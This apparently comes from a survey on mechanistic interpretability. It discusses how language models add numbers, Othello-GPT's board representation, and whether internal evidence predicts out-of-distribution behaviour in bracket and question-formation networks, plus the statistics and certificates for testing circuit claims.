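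The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where one observation started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature helps produce the answer there too. The replacement doesn't test for a carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce one.

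The feature covers only a small part of addition but works in very different contexts, so a partial rule can still be general across contexts. The researchers chose these examples from text on which the feature was active, so the examples don't show how reliably the model uses the feature whenever it needs to add.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Claude's two pathways could correspond to parts of a helix, because the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the one with period 100 gives the approximate size. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled also partly fit this description. For example, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a pattern with period 10. But some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit simple waves, so the helix can't be the whole explanation.

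One neuron can even fit both accounts. Let u and v be the angles of the two numbers on the circle with period 10. The cosine of their sum can come from a few simple operations:

$$\cos(u+v) = \tfrac12\left[(\cos u+\cos v)^2-(\sin u+\sin v)^2-\cos 2u-\cos 2v\right]$$

Suppose one neuron computes the first square and another computes the second. Neither neuron adds the numbers, but combining their outputs with two terms that each depend on a single number gives the exact cosine of the summed angle. Real neurons don't compute exact squares, but many together can approximate the same result. A neuron that responded only to positive values of cos u + cos v would be most active when both numbers ended in 0. A researcher who classified neurons by the sums that activate them most would label it "both numbers end in 0", while one who knew the formula would call it part of a rotation.

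The two accounts conflict over whether GPT-J computes every sum by the same operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that it does, while Nikankin and colleagues propose that different neurons handle different groups of sums. Their experiments are hard to compare directly. Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts and numbers up to 300, and the model got 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions and used numbers below 100, and the model got 80.5% right. The two teams may therefore have studied partly different circuits.

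An experiment on the missing step could test whether GPT-J adds angles or uses separate heuristics for separate groups of sums. A researcher would rotate the first number's position on the period-10 circle by a chosen angle, leave the other circles alone, and measure how far the sum's position had rotated after layer 18. If GPT-J adds angles on each circle separately, the sum's position should rotate by the same amount for every pair of numbers. If it uses separate heuristics, the sum's position should rotate correctly for some pairs and not for others. The test should include angles that fall between whole numbers, such as 18°, because a table of digits has no entry for them.

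The researcher would first have to show that moving the whole helix from one number to another works. Otherwise, a failed test might only mean that the intervention had damaged the activation. A sufficiently detailed set of heuristics could still pass the test, but its neurons would then together carry out a rotation, and the only remaining disagreement would be about how to describe them.

The models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the work concerns models that store a short number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models splitting numbers into single digits might work differently, because column addition depends on separate digits.

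### A board computed by local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. They never gave the model the board itself, but they could use probes to read the state of each square from its activations.

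The researchers then changed the activations until the probes read a chosen square as the other colour, and let the model continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the changed board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board. A model that looked up answers for familiar positions would have no answer for these boards, so the results support the claim that the model uses its record of the board to choose moves. The researchers had trained the probes to read the board, not to produce the desired moves, so the search for an intervention is less likely to have solved the task itself.

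Two years later, other researchers found that the same kind of model works by many heuristics. This is consistent with the earlier result, because changing the board record tests only what happens after the model has computed it. The model could compute each square using a set of local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to a particular square, the next square holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond holds the player's own, one rule might change the colour of the middle disc. Another rule would do the same in a different direction. Later parts of the model could use the resulting board regardless of which rules produced it.

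Local rules could also handle the final step. Each would check for an empty square, followed in one direction by one to six of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. An Othello board has 960 such patterns, excluding those that start on the four squares occupied from the beginning. A move is legal whenever at least one pattern fits. A model that checked all 960 would therefore follow the rule for legal moves on every possible board, although each check covers only one line of squares.

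Whether a model uses one rule or many can therefore depend on the stage of the computation. Othello-GPT may use many rules to update the board, keep a single consistent record of it, and use many more rules to choose a move. GPT-J stores each number in the same format and has many neurons that promote answers, but nobody has shown whether it uses one operation or many to compute the sum in between.

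Nikankin and colleagues argue that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that no arithmetic heuristic is likely to cover all possible results. An Othello board has a fixed size, so a complete list of patterns stays complete. Numbers can always get longer, and a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers between 1,150 and 1,180. Longer numbers therefore require more such neurons, whereas column addition uses the same steps for numbers of any length.

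## Can internal evidence predict answers to untested inputs?

If a researcher knows how a circuit adds, she should be able to predict its answers to sums nobody has tried, such as sums of longer numbers. She can write down her predictions, run the network on those sums and compare.

Such a prediction tests scope because it uses internal evidence from one set of inputs to predict the answers to another. It also combines internal and behavioural evidence. A network's correct sums of numbers below 57 can't show whether it follows addition or quus, but its activations on those sums might. The researcher can use those activations to predict the network's answers for larger numbers, then run the network to check. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale when their account of how GPT-2 small detects repeated names led them to add the sentence about Mary.

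### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and n is the length of the string, the rules are

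$$\text{counting: } o(n)=c(n) \qquad\quad \text{nesting: } o(n)=c(n) \text{ and } o(j)\ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

| String | Opening minus closing brackets after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | strings like this |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | strings like this |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | never |

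A network could label every training string correctly with either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that the two rules label differently, like the last one in the table. Strings like the training data are called in-distribution, and strings that differ from them systematically, as these 1,000 do, are called out-of-distribution.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the starting weights, the order of the examples and the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new in-distribution strings, but they disagreed widely on out-of-distribution strings. Sixty-six labelled every out-of-distribution string true, as the counting rule requires. The nesting rule requires labelling them all false. Twenty-eight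 networks did this for at least 90% of the strings, but only three did it for all of them.

Another 18 networks labelled an out-of-distribution string true whenever it began with an opening bracket. This heuristic mislabels half of the false strings in the training data, so these networks must have used a different procedure on that data. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings like those in the training data.

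The researchers conclude that networks follow one rule or another rather than falling along a continuum. This describes the one-layer networks better than the three-layer ones, whose answers varied greatly. By the researchers' criterion, only 53% of the networks settled close to either the counting rule or the nesting rule during training.

### Predicting the rule from attention

The networks produced their output at a marker after the last bracket, where each attention head gives more weight to some earlier positions than to others. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated what they call violations, positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, from the rest. In `())(`, the only violation is the third symbol. Violations also occur in false training strings such as `()))`, so the researchers could identify these heads without out-of-distribution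 strings.

They called a head hierarchical if it made this separation in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Some of these heads always gave more weight to violations. Others, called sign-matching heads, favoured violations if the last bracket was a violation and the other positions if it wasn't. Among the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only heads that always favoured violations, and 8% had both.

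The one-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards the nesting rule, meaning that they labelled more than half of the out-of-distribution strings false. Of all the deeper networks that leaned this way, 68% had a hierarchical head and 32% did not.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other ways of predicting the rule. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

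| Evidence used for the prediction | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Internal evidence was useful for predicting the rule when the settings were new, but for familiar settings, a researcher could predict it better from the settings themselves. However, general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did, even though these statistics don't involve violations. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on understanding what the heads do.

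A second experiment used 79 transformers that turned statements into questions. Their training data included examples such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", which becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

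Li and colleagues looked for early heads that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had at least one such head, and 76% of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on the new sentences. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 networks favoured that rule, so knowing that a network has such a head improves the prediction only modestly. It is also unclear what these heads track, because the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary in every in-distribution sentence, and a head that attends to it could be tracking either property.

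### Predictive heads that work against the rule

To find out whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues made every attention head give equal weight to all earlier positions. This ablation made networks follow the nesting rule less if they had heads that always favoured violations, and more if they had sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads therefore seemed to suppress the rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, instead of equal weights, gave the same results.

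For this comparison, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings. When they instead used behaviour on in-distribution strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the out-of-distribution strings. A researcher would therefore not have picked out exactly the same suppressing heads in advance, although hierarchical heads of both types predicted the nesting rule under either classification.

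The ablation lowered accuracy on in-distribution strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who ablated the heads only on familiar strings could therefore conclude that they barely mattered, even though the network's answers to unfamiliar strings depended on them.

Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A simpler explanation, which requires no backup circuits, may be that the ablated networks can no longer check nesting but can still count. Counting is enough to label every in-distribution string correctly, and a head that gives all positions equal weight can still measure the proportion of opening brackets.

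Ablating the predictive heads in the question-formation networks had almost no effect. It changed the networks' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 networks still handled the in-distribution sentences perfectly. Li and colleagues describe the suppression they found in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

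Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that successful theories describe real things, while instrumentalists hold that the purpose of theories is to predict observations. On this second view, a researcher can treat hierarchical attention as a sign of the nesting rule without claiming that it implements the rule. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without altering any genes. They add that altering genes can disturb unrelated processes, much as an ablation can.

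This is a reasonable defence of the method if the aim is to predict behaviour. It doesn't support the claim that a circuit implements a rule, because that claim is partly about the circuit's causal role. The method also requires many trained networks whose out-of-distribution behaviour is already known, so that researchers can learn which internal signs go with which rule. Researchers studying a single large language model usually have no such collection.

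### Checking whether the model computed a variable

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that only the features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change. They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by trying to predict which of its answers were correct.

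Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. For the task of naming the person who isn't repeated, they started from an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt.

1. They collected ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly, called the verified set.
2. They used distributed alignment search on these prompts to find the activations that carry the variable.
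3. They ran the model on a new prompt and recorded those activations.
4. They inserted the recorded activations into runs on several verified prompts.
5. They counted how often the model then gave the name that the algorithm predicts.

Suppose the new prompt says that Du Fu and Su Shi were working at the school and that Su Shi decided to give someone a book. The answer is Du Fu, the first name. In one verified prompt, the names are Mary and John, and Mary is repeated, so the answer is John, the second name. If the model's activations on the new prompt encode "first", inserting them into its run on the verified prompt should change the answer from John to Mary. If they encode the position less clearly, the swap will fail on some of the verified prompts.

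In the notation used earlier for interchange interventions, the score for a new prompt t is

$$\mathrm{Score}(t)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\!\left[N^{L\leftarrow t}(b_i)=H^{V\leftarrow v}(b_i)\right]$$

Here b₁ to b<sub>k</sub> are the verified prompts, L is the location of the activations, and v is the value that the variable V should have for the new prompt. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single source. A high score means the model probably computed the variable correctly, so the method predicts a correct answer.

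In the missing-name task, Huang and colleagues infer v either from the new prompt or from the model's answer to that prompt. Inferring it from the prompt amounts to already knowing the correct answer, which gives the method an advantage over competing methods. When v comes from the model's answer, the method can miss errors. If the model clearly computed "second" when it should have computed "first", and answered accordingly, the swaps would all succeed and the method would rate the wrong answer as reliable.

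Another method, value probing, takes less compute because it doesn't require the extra runs on verified prompts. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same activations. The classifier gives each possible value a probability, and the highest probability is the score. The score should be low when the activations lie between the patterns for two values. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, neither method needs examples of wrong answers to predict correctness.

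Huang and colleagues used five tasks:

- giving the name that isn't repeated
- checking whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions
- following an instruction to pretend not to know anything about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

They knew the model's mechanism in some detail only for the first two. For the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from law to algebra, they used only the position of the chosen option and had no explanation of how the model worked out the answer.

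They chose two changes to each task that should not affect the procedure for solving it but that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. For example, writing the names in Chinese lowered accuracy from 98% to 83%. For comparison, they also predicted correctness from the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) and from ordinary probes, which were trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for one change to each task, using the best version of each method. Half of the test answers were correct and, as before, guessing scores 0.5.

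| Change to the task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing name: names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price: different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Country: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: a distracting fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

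Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed tasks, and it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar prompts. On the original price task, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's to 0.86. The probe had evidently learned signs of a correct answer that were specific to the original prompts.

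A further test varied the cities used as examples in the prompt. With examples from Vietnam, counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, where the model made more errors, counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93 but the best confidence score fell to 0.74.

Using causal activations doesn't always give better predictions. Value probing, which uses activations that carry a causal variable, did worse than confidence on several changed tasks. Huang and colleagues also found early-layer activations that had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer. If so, the variable has a causal role, but the error happens later.

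### Why the two results are compatible

Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted which rule each would follow on new strings, without running the networks on any of those strings. They found that heads can predict a rule without helping to implement it. Huang and colleagues studied one model at a time and predicted which of its answers to new prompts were correct, after running it on those prompts and recording its activations. They found that causal features predict correctness best when prompts change.

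A by-product of learning can help researchers compare networks. Suppose training that leads to the nesting rule also tends to produce sign-matching heads. Finding these heads in a network then makes it more likely that the network has learned the rule, even if the heads slightly interfere with it. But the heads are present every time the network runs, so researchers can't use their presence to tell which of its answers are correct. To do that, they need something that changes when the computation goes wrong, and the variables the model uses are good candidates.

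The studies also use different interventions. Li and colleagues flattened the attention of whole heads, which shows whether the attention pattern matters but reveals little about what it contributes. Huang and colleagues transferred the value of a particular variable and compared the result with a specific prediction.

Each study weakens the other's more general claims. The bracket networks are a counterexample to the view that only features a model uses can predict its behaviour. The hierarchical heads, however, became less predictive under new training settings, with the AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.73. By Huang and colleagues' argument, such a drop would be expected of a feature that accompanies the rule without producing it.

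### Building inputs that mislead a counter

An account of a mechanism can also suggest where the mechanism will fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so its input doesn't directly show how long a line is. It has to infer the maximum from earlier lines, track the number of characters in the current one, and calculate whether the next word will fit.

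In one prompt, each line can have at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the total to 51 including the space before it, so the model starts a new line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which would bring the total to only 46, and the model continues on the same line.

The researchers found ten features that respond to different but overlapping ranges of the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. Averaged over many texts, the activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. As with the neurons that add numbers, a researcher can describe these activations as a set of detectors for particular ranges or as one continuous quantity.

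According to Gurnee and colleagues, several attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the maximum line width. Each head responds most strongly when the two counts differ by a certain amount, and together the heads estimate how many characters are left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the predicted next word.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's activations. Removing the directions that carry the character count greatly increased the model's errors when the correct next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the part of the activations that represents 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

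They also used the account to construct sequences of characters, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the attention heads involved in counting and distort the model's estimate of its position in the line. Li and colleagues cite this as a case where researchers inspected attention patterns, proposed a specific way for the model to fail and then confirmed it. A random sample of ordinary text probably wouldn't include such sequences, and an account that didn't mention those heads would give no reason to try them. The illusions show that the mechanism can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary text, because they were built to cause failures.

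The account also suggests that the model's estimate should be less precise on long lines, because the features cover wider ranges at higher counts. If so, the model should more often misjudge whether a word fits when the maximum is 150 characters than when it is 30, which a survey could test. The researchers report that the model adapted to every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters, and predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. Any loss of precision may therefore be small, or may show only when a word barely fits.

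### A contest on olympiad problems

Most of the predictions so far concern simple tasks with known procedures. A contest now under way tests whether researchers can make similar predictions about models that solve difficult mathematics problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which uses some of the problems and most successful models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems.

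Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after changes of that type. The organisers are writing a short program for each problem that computes the answer from its numbers, so that they can produce many variants with known answers. Some changes reword the problem, rename its variables, or add irrelevant information or typos. Others remove a necessary premise to test whether the model notices that the problem has no solution.

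Let X be the original problem and Δ the set of changed versions. For a model M that solves X, the label is

$$\text{label}(X,M,\Delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } M \text{ fails on a majority of the versions in } \Delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A label of 1 means the model is robust on that problem. This is a weaker standard than following a general rule, since a model that failed on 40% of the variants would still count as robust. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, which should remove many cases like this. They expect about 1,200 labelled cases for developing methods and 240 for the final test, from 180 problems and at least eight models.

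In the organisers' published examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after they added typing errors. These examples show that such changes can affect strong models, but not how often they do.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one model with eight billion weights, using a sample of the data where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the problem was right 58.37% of the time, with a reported margin of 7.5 percentage points, so it may be barely better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves the problem.

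Even a much better score in the contest wouldn't necessarily come from understanding a mechanism, because the rules allow entries to use output probabilities and other behavioural measurements as well as activations and weights. To find out what the internal evidence adds, the organisers would need to compare the best entries with equally well-developed methods that use only behavioural measurements.

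The contest has no results yet. Its website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, gives 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December.

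## How many tests does each kind of claim need?

A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an account if rival accounts made the result unlikely. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the rule is true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the rival is true})}$$

A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 20. A researcher who beforehand thought the rule and the rival equally likely would now favour the rule by 20 to 1. One who thought the rule a hundred times less likely than the rival would still favour the rival by 5 to 1.

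### Correct answers and interventions

Suppose the rival gives the right answer on 99% of inputs. One correct answer from the network barely favours the rule, but 300 correct answers to random inputs give a ratio of 1/0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20. The number of correct answers needed rises quickly as the rival gets more accurate. The procedure that looks for carries in only the five columns to the right is wrong on about one ten-digit sum in 44,000, so it takes about 132,000 correct answers to reach a ratio of 20 against it. A complete lookup table is right on every input, so the ratio stays at 1 however many sums the network gets right.

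Suppose the researcher swaps an activation and the network gives the answer that the rule predicts. Swaps are imperfect, so she might expect this answer 90% of the time if the rule is true. If the rival would produce the same answer only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. Two independent successes give 18² = 324. A failed swap has a ratio of 0.1/0.95, which favours the rival by 9.5 to 1.

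The second success counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Repeating the same swap on the same two inputs adds nothing, because the network will do the same thing again. The ratio also depends on how many answers are possible. If the network can output only yes or no, a rival explanation might match the prediction half the time. Each success then gives a ratio of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and it takes six in a row for the product to pass 20.

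Even a ratio of 324 is evidence only about the circuit's role on the inputs tested. If both swaps used numbers below 57, a circuit that adds such numbers normally but otherwise outputs 5 would have been just as likely to pass. The swaps therefore give a ratio of 1 between that rule and ordinary addition, but testing a single sum, 68 + 57, could distinguish them.

### Excluding rivals and testing severely

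Choosing tests on which rival hypotheses disagree is an old recommendation. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their researchers routinely list alternative hypotheses, run an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and then split the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones. In one of his examples, Meselson and Stahl labelled the two strands of DNA and so settled whether they stay together or separate when a cell divides. Platt also recommended working with several hypotheses at once, because people who have only one become attached to it and start to force the facts to fit it.

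The swap from (2, 4, 7) into (1, 2, 3) in the three-number adder is close to Platt's ideal, since each of the eight combinations of numbers that the activation could carry would give a different answer. But Platt's procedure excludes only hypotheses on the list, and he acknowledged that drawing up the list takes invention. If the swap is noisy, it makes some hypotheses less likely but doesn't strictly exclude any.

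Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires that the data agree with a claim and that they would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee this. She discusses the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white and the rival that all swans are black. A single white swan favours the first by an infinite ratio, because the second makes it impossible. Yet it does little to rule out that only 30% of swans are white. Similarly, showing that the network uses an activation does little to show that the activation carries x + y if y + z would have given the same answer.

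Mayo's other concern is selection. Suppose a researcher tries one swap along each of 50 directions and reports one that gave the predicted answer. Taken alone, that success has a likelihood ratio of 18. But if every direction had an independent 5% chance of success under the rival, the chance of at least one success was 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Finding one was almost as likely under the rival as under the rule, so the search provides almost no evidence for choosing between them. Some statisticians hold that the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence in the data, however the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. She can safely apply that view to a circuit found by searching only if she calculates the probability of everything the search could have turned up. A simpler remedy is to keep the direction the search found and test it on new inputs.

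### The minimum number of interventions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many tests a claim needs when the researcher has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false, not just one chosen rival. They call a procedure a certificate if its chance of ever asserting a false claim is at most α, however long the experiment runs and however often the researcher checks the results. The cost depends on the information distance:

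$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'}\; \sum_a w_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

Here θ is the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of test, w<sub>a</sub> is the share of tests of that kind, and P<sup>a</sup> gives the probabilities of that test's outcomes. D<sub>KL</sub> is the average log-likelihood ratio from one test when θ is true. D* is therefore the average evidence per test, using the best mix of tests, against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out.

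A certificate that is sure to succeed on a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

tests. If D* is zero, no number of tests will do, and the certificate will assert the claim with probability α at most.

The same calculation works for a single rival. A correct answer to a sum provides evidence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, against a rival that is right 99% of the time. A swap that succeeds with probability 0.9 under the claim and 0.05 under its rival provides 2.38, averaged over successes and failures. With α at 0.05, the evidence needed is log(1/α), or about 3.0, so the minimum is 298 sums or 1.3 swaps. One swap provides more evidence than 200 sums, but the two tests address different kinds of rival.

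He and colleagues apply the theory mainly to claims about success rates. Suppose a set of components passes 94% of interchange interventions and the researcher wants to certify that its rate is above 90%. The false mechanism closest to the truth has a rate of exactly 90%, so

$$D^* = 0.94\log\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06\log\frac{0.06}{0.10} \approx 0.0102$$

and the minimum is 3.0/0.0102, or about 293 interventions. If the true rate is 92%, the minimum rises to about 1,260, and at 91% to about 5,230. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. The certificate that He and colleagues built for these cases had to consider 42 candidate sets and took a median of 1,280 interventions for the first and 22,500 for the last.

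This largely avoids the problem with the swans, but it does so by replacing the claim "this circuit adds", which has no complete list of alternatives, with "these components pass more than 90% of swaps". The only alternative to the new claim is that the rate is 90% or lower.

### Identical outputs, different mechanisms

He and colleagues built two small networks for which D* is exactly zero if the researcher can only set the input and read the output. The first has four units, each of which computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. Two steps after the researcher sets the input, the output matches it 57.8% of the time in both networks, from all 16 starting states.

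The networks differ in integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. It is 0.28 bits in the first network and zero in the chain. Observing only the inputs and outputs can't reveal this difference, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

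The outputs of the corresponding units match after a delay of two steps but differ after one or three, so a behavioural test with another delay could distinguish the networks. The example proves only that a particular set of behavioural tests can be completely uninformative. It also concerns integrated information, so it doesn't show two networks following different rules for the same task.

A second experiment is closer to circuit research. He and colleagues trained 30 networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried the running result, they let each network read the first three symbols of two strings, swapped the activations of a set of units between the two, and then fed in the same three more symbols after each. If those units carry the result,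 the network should answer as though it had read the other string's beginning. There are only 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending, so they could calculate every success rate exactly.

The researchers defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had one of three, and one had one of four. Perfect accuracy therefore didn't determine where the networks kept the result. The same odd-or-even variable can be spread over two units or four, so different sizes don't imply different rules. The size also depends on the threshold. During one network's training, it fell from four to three only because the best set of three units crossed 90%.

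### Certifying circuits in language models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights on three tasks: finding the name that isn't repeated, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. In each case, they wanted to know how many attention heads carry the answer at the last position of the prompt. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and counted a success if the model then preferred that answer.

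For each model and task, the researchers used a search to propose small sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate their success rates. They then wrote down their claims, such as "at most three heads suffice at a threshold of 90%", and how many interventions they expected each claim to need. They ran the certificates only after that, using a new pair of prompts for every intervention. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell inside the predicted range, which was meant to contain it 80% of the time.

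The 220 successes are weaker evidence about circuits than they seem, because the researchers registered only claims that had already held in the pilot. The accurate predictions of how many tests each claim would need are more useful, because they let a researcher find out beforehand whether testing a claim is feasible. The claims are that particular heads are enough to transfer an answer. They don't cover how the model worked out that answer, or whether its method is a general rule.

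The risk of skipping a certificate is easiest to see in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, for which He and colleagues had computed the success rate of every set drawn from 14 influential heads. Researchers usually score the candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report whether the best score passes the threshold. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure led to false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Using certificates led to no such errors in 3,600 attempts.

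These errors have two causes. With 100 prompts, a set with a true success rate of 90% typically scores about three points above or below that, so a gap of half a point is too small to detect. There were also 470 candidate sets in GPT-2 small and 106 in each of the other models, so the set with the best score probably scored above its true rate by chance. Half a point may not matter to a researcher who needs only a rough figure, but a claim that a circuit has three heads and not four can depend entirely on a difference that small. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads had a success rate of 90.5%, and certifying that they passed 90% took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair reached 96.3%, and 528 interventions were enough.

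### "Some small circuit suffices" and "no smaller one does"

To show that some set of three heads suffices, a researcher needs to find only one set that passes the test, however many others fail. She must correct for having searched, but the evidence she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 470 candidates, she needs log(470/0.05) = 9.1, compared with log(1/0.05) = 3.0 for a single candidate. He et al. reduced the correction further by giving more weight to sets that the search proposed early. They didn't have to correct for the vast number of sets that were never proposed.

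To show that no smaller set of components is enough, a researcher has to test every smaller set. One of the audited models has 336 attention heads, which form 56,280 pairs. On the task of recalling capitals, certifying that three heads were enough took 100 interventions, while certifying that no pair was enough took 114,148.

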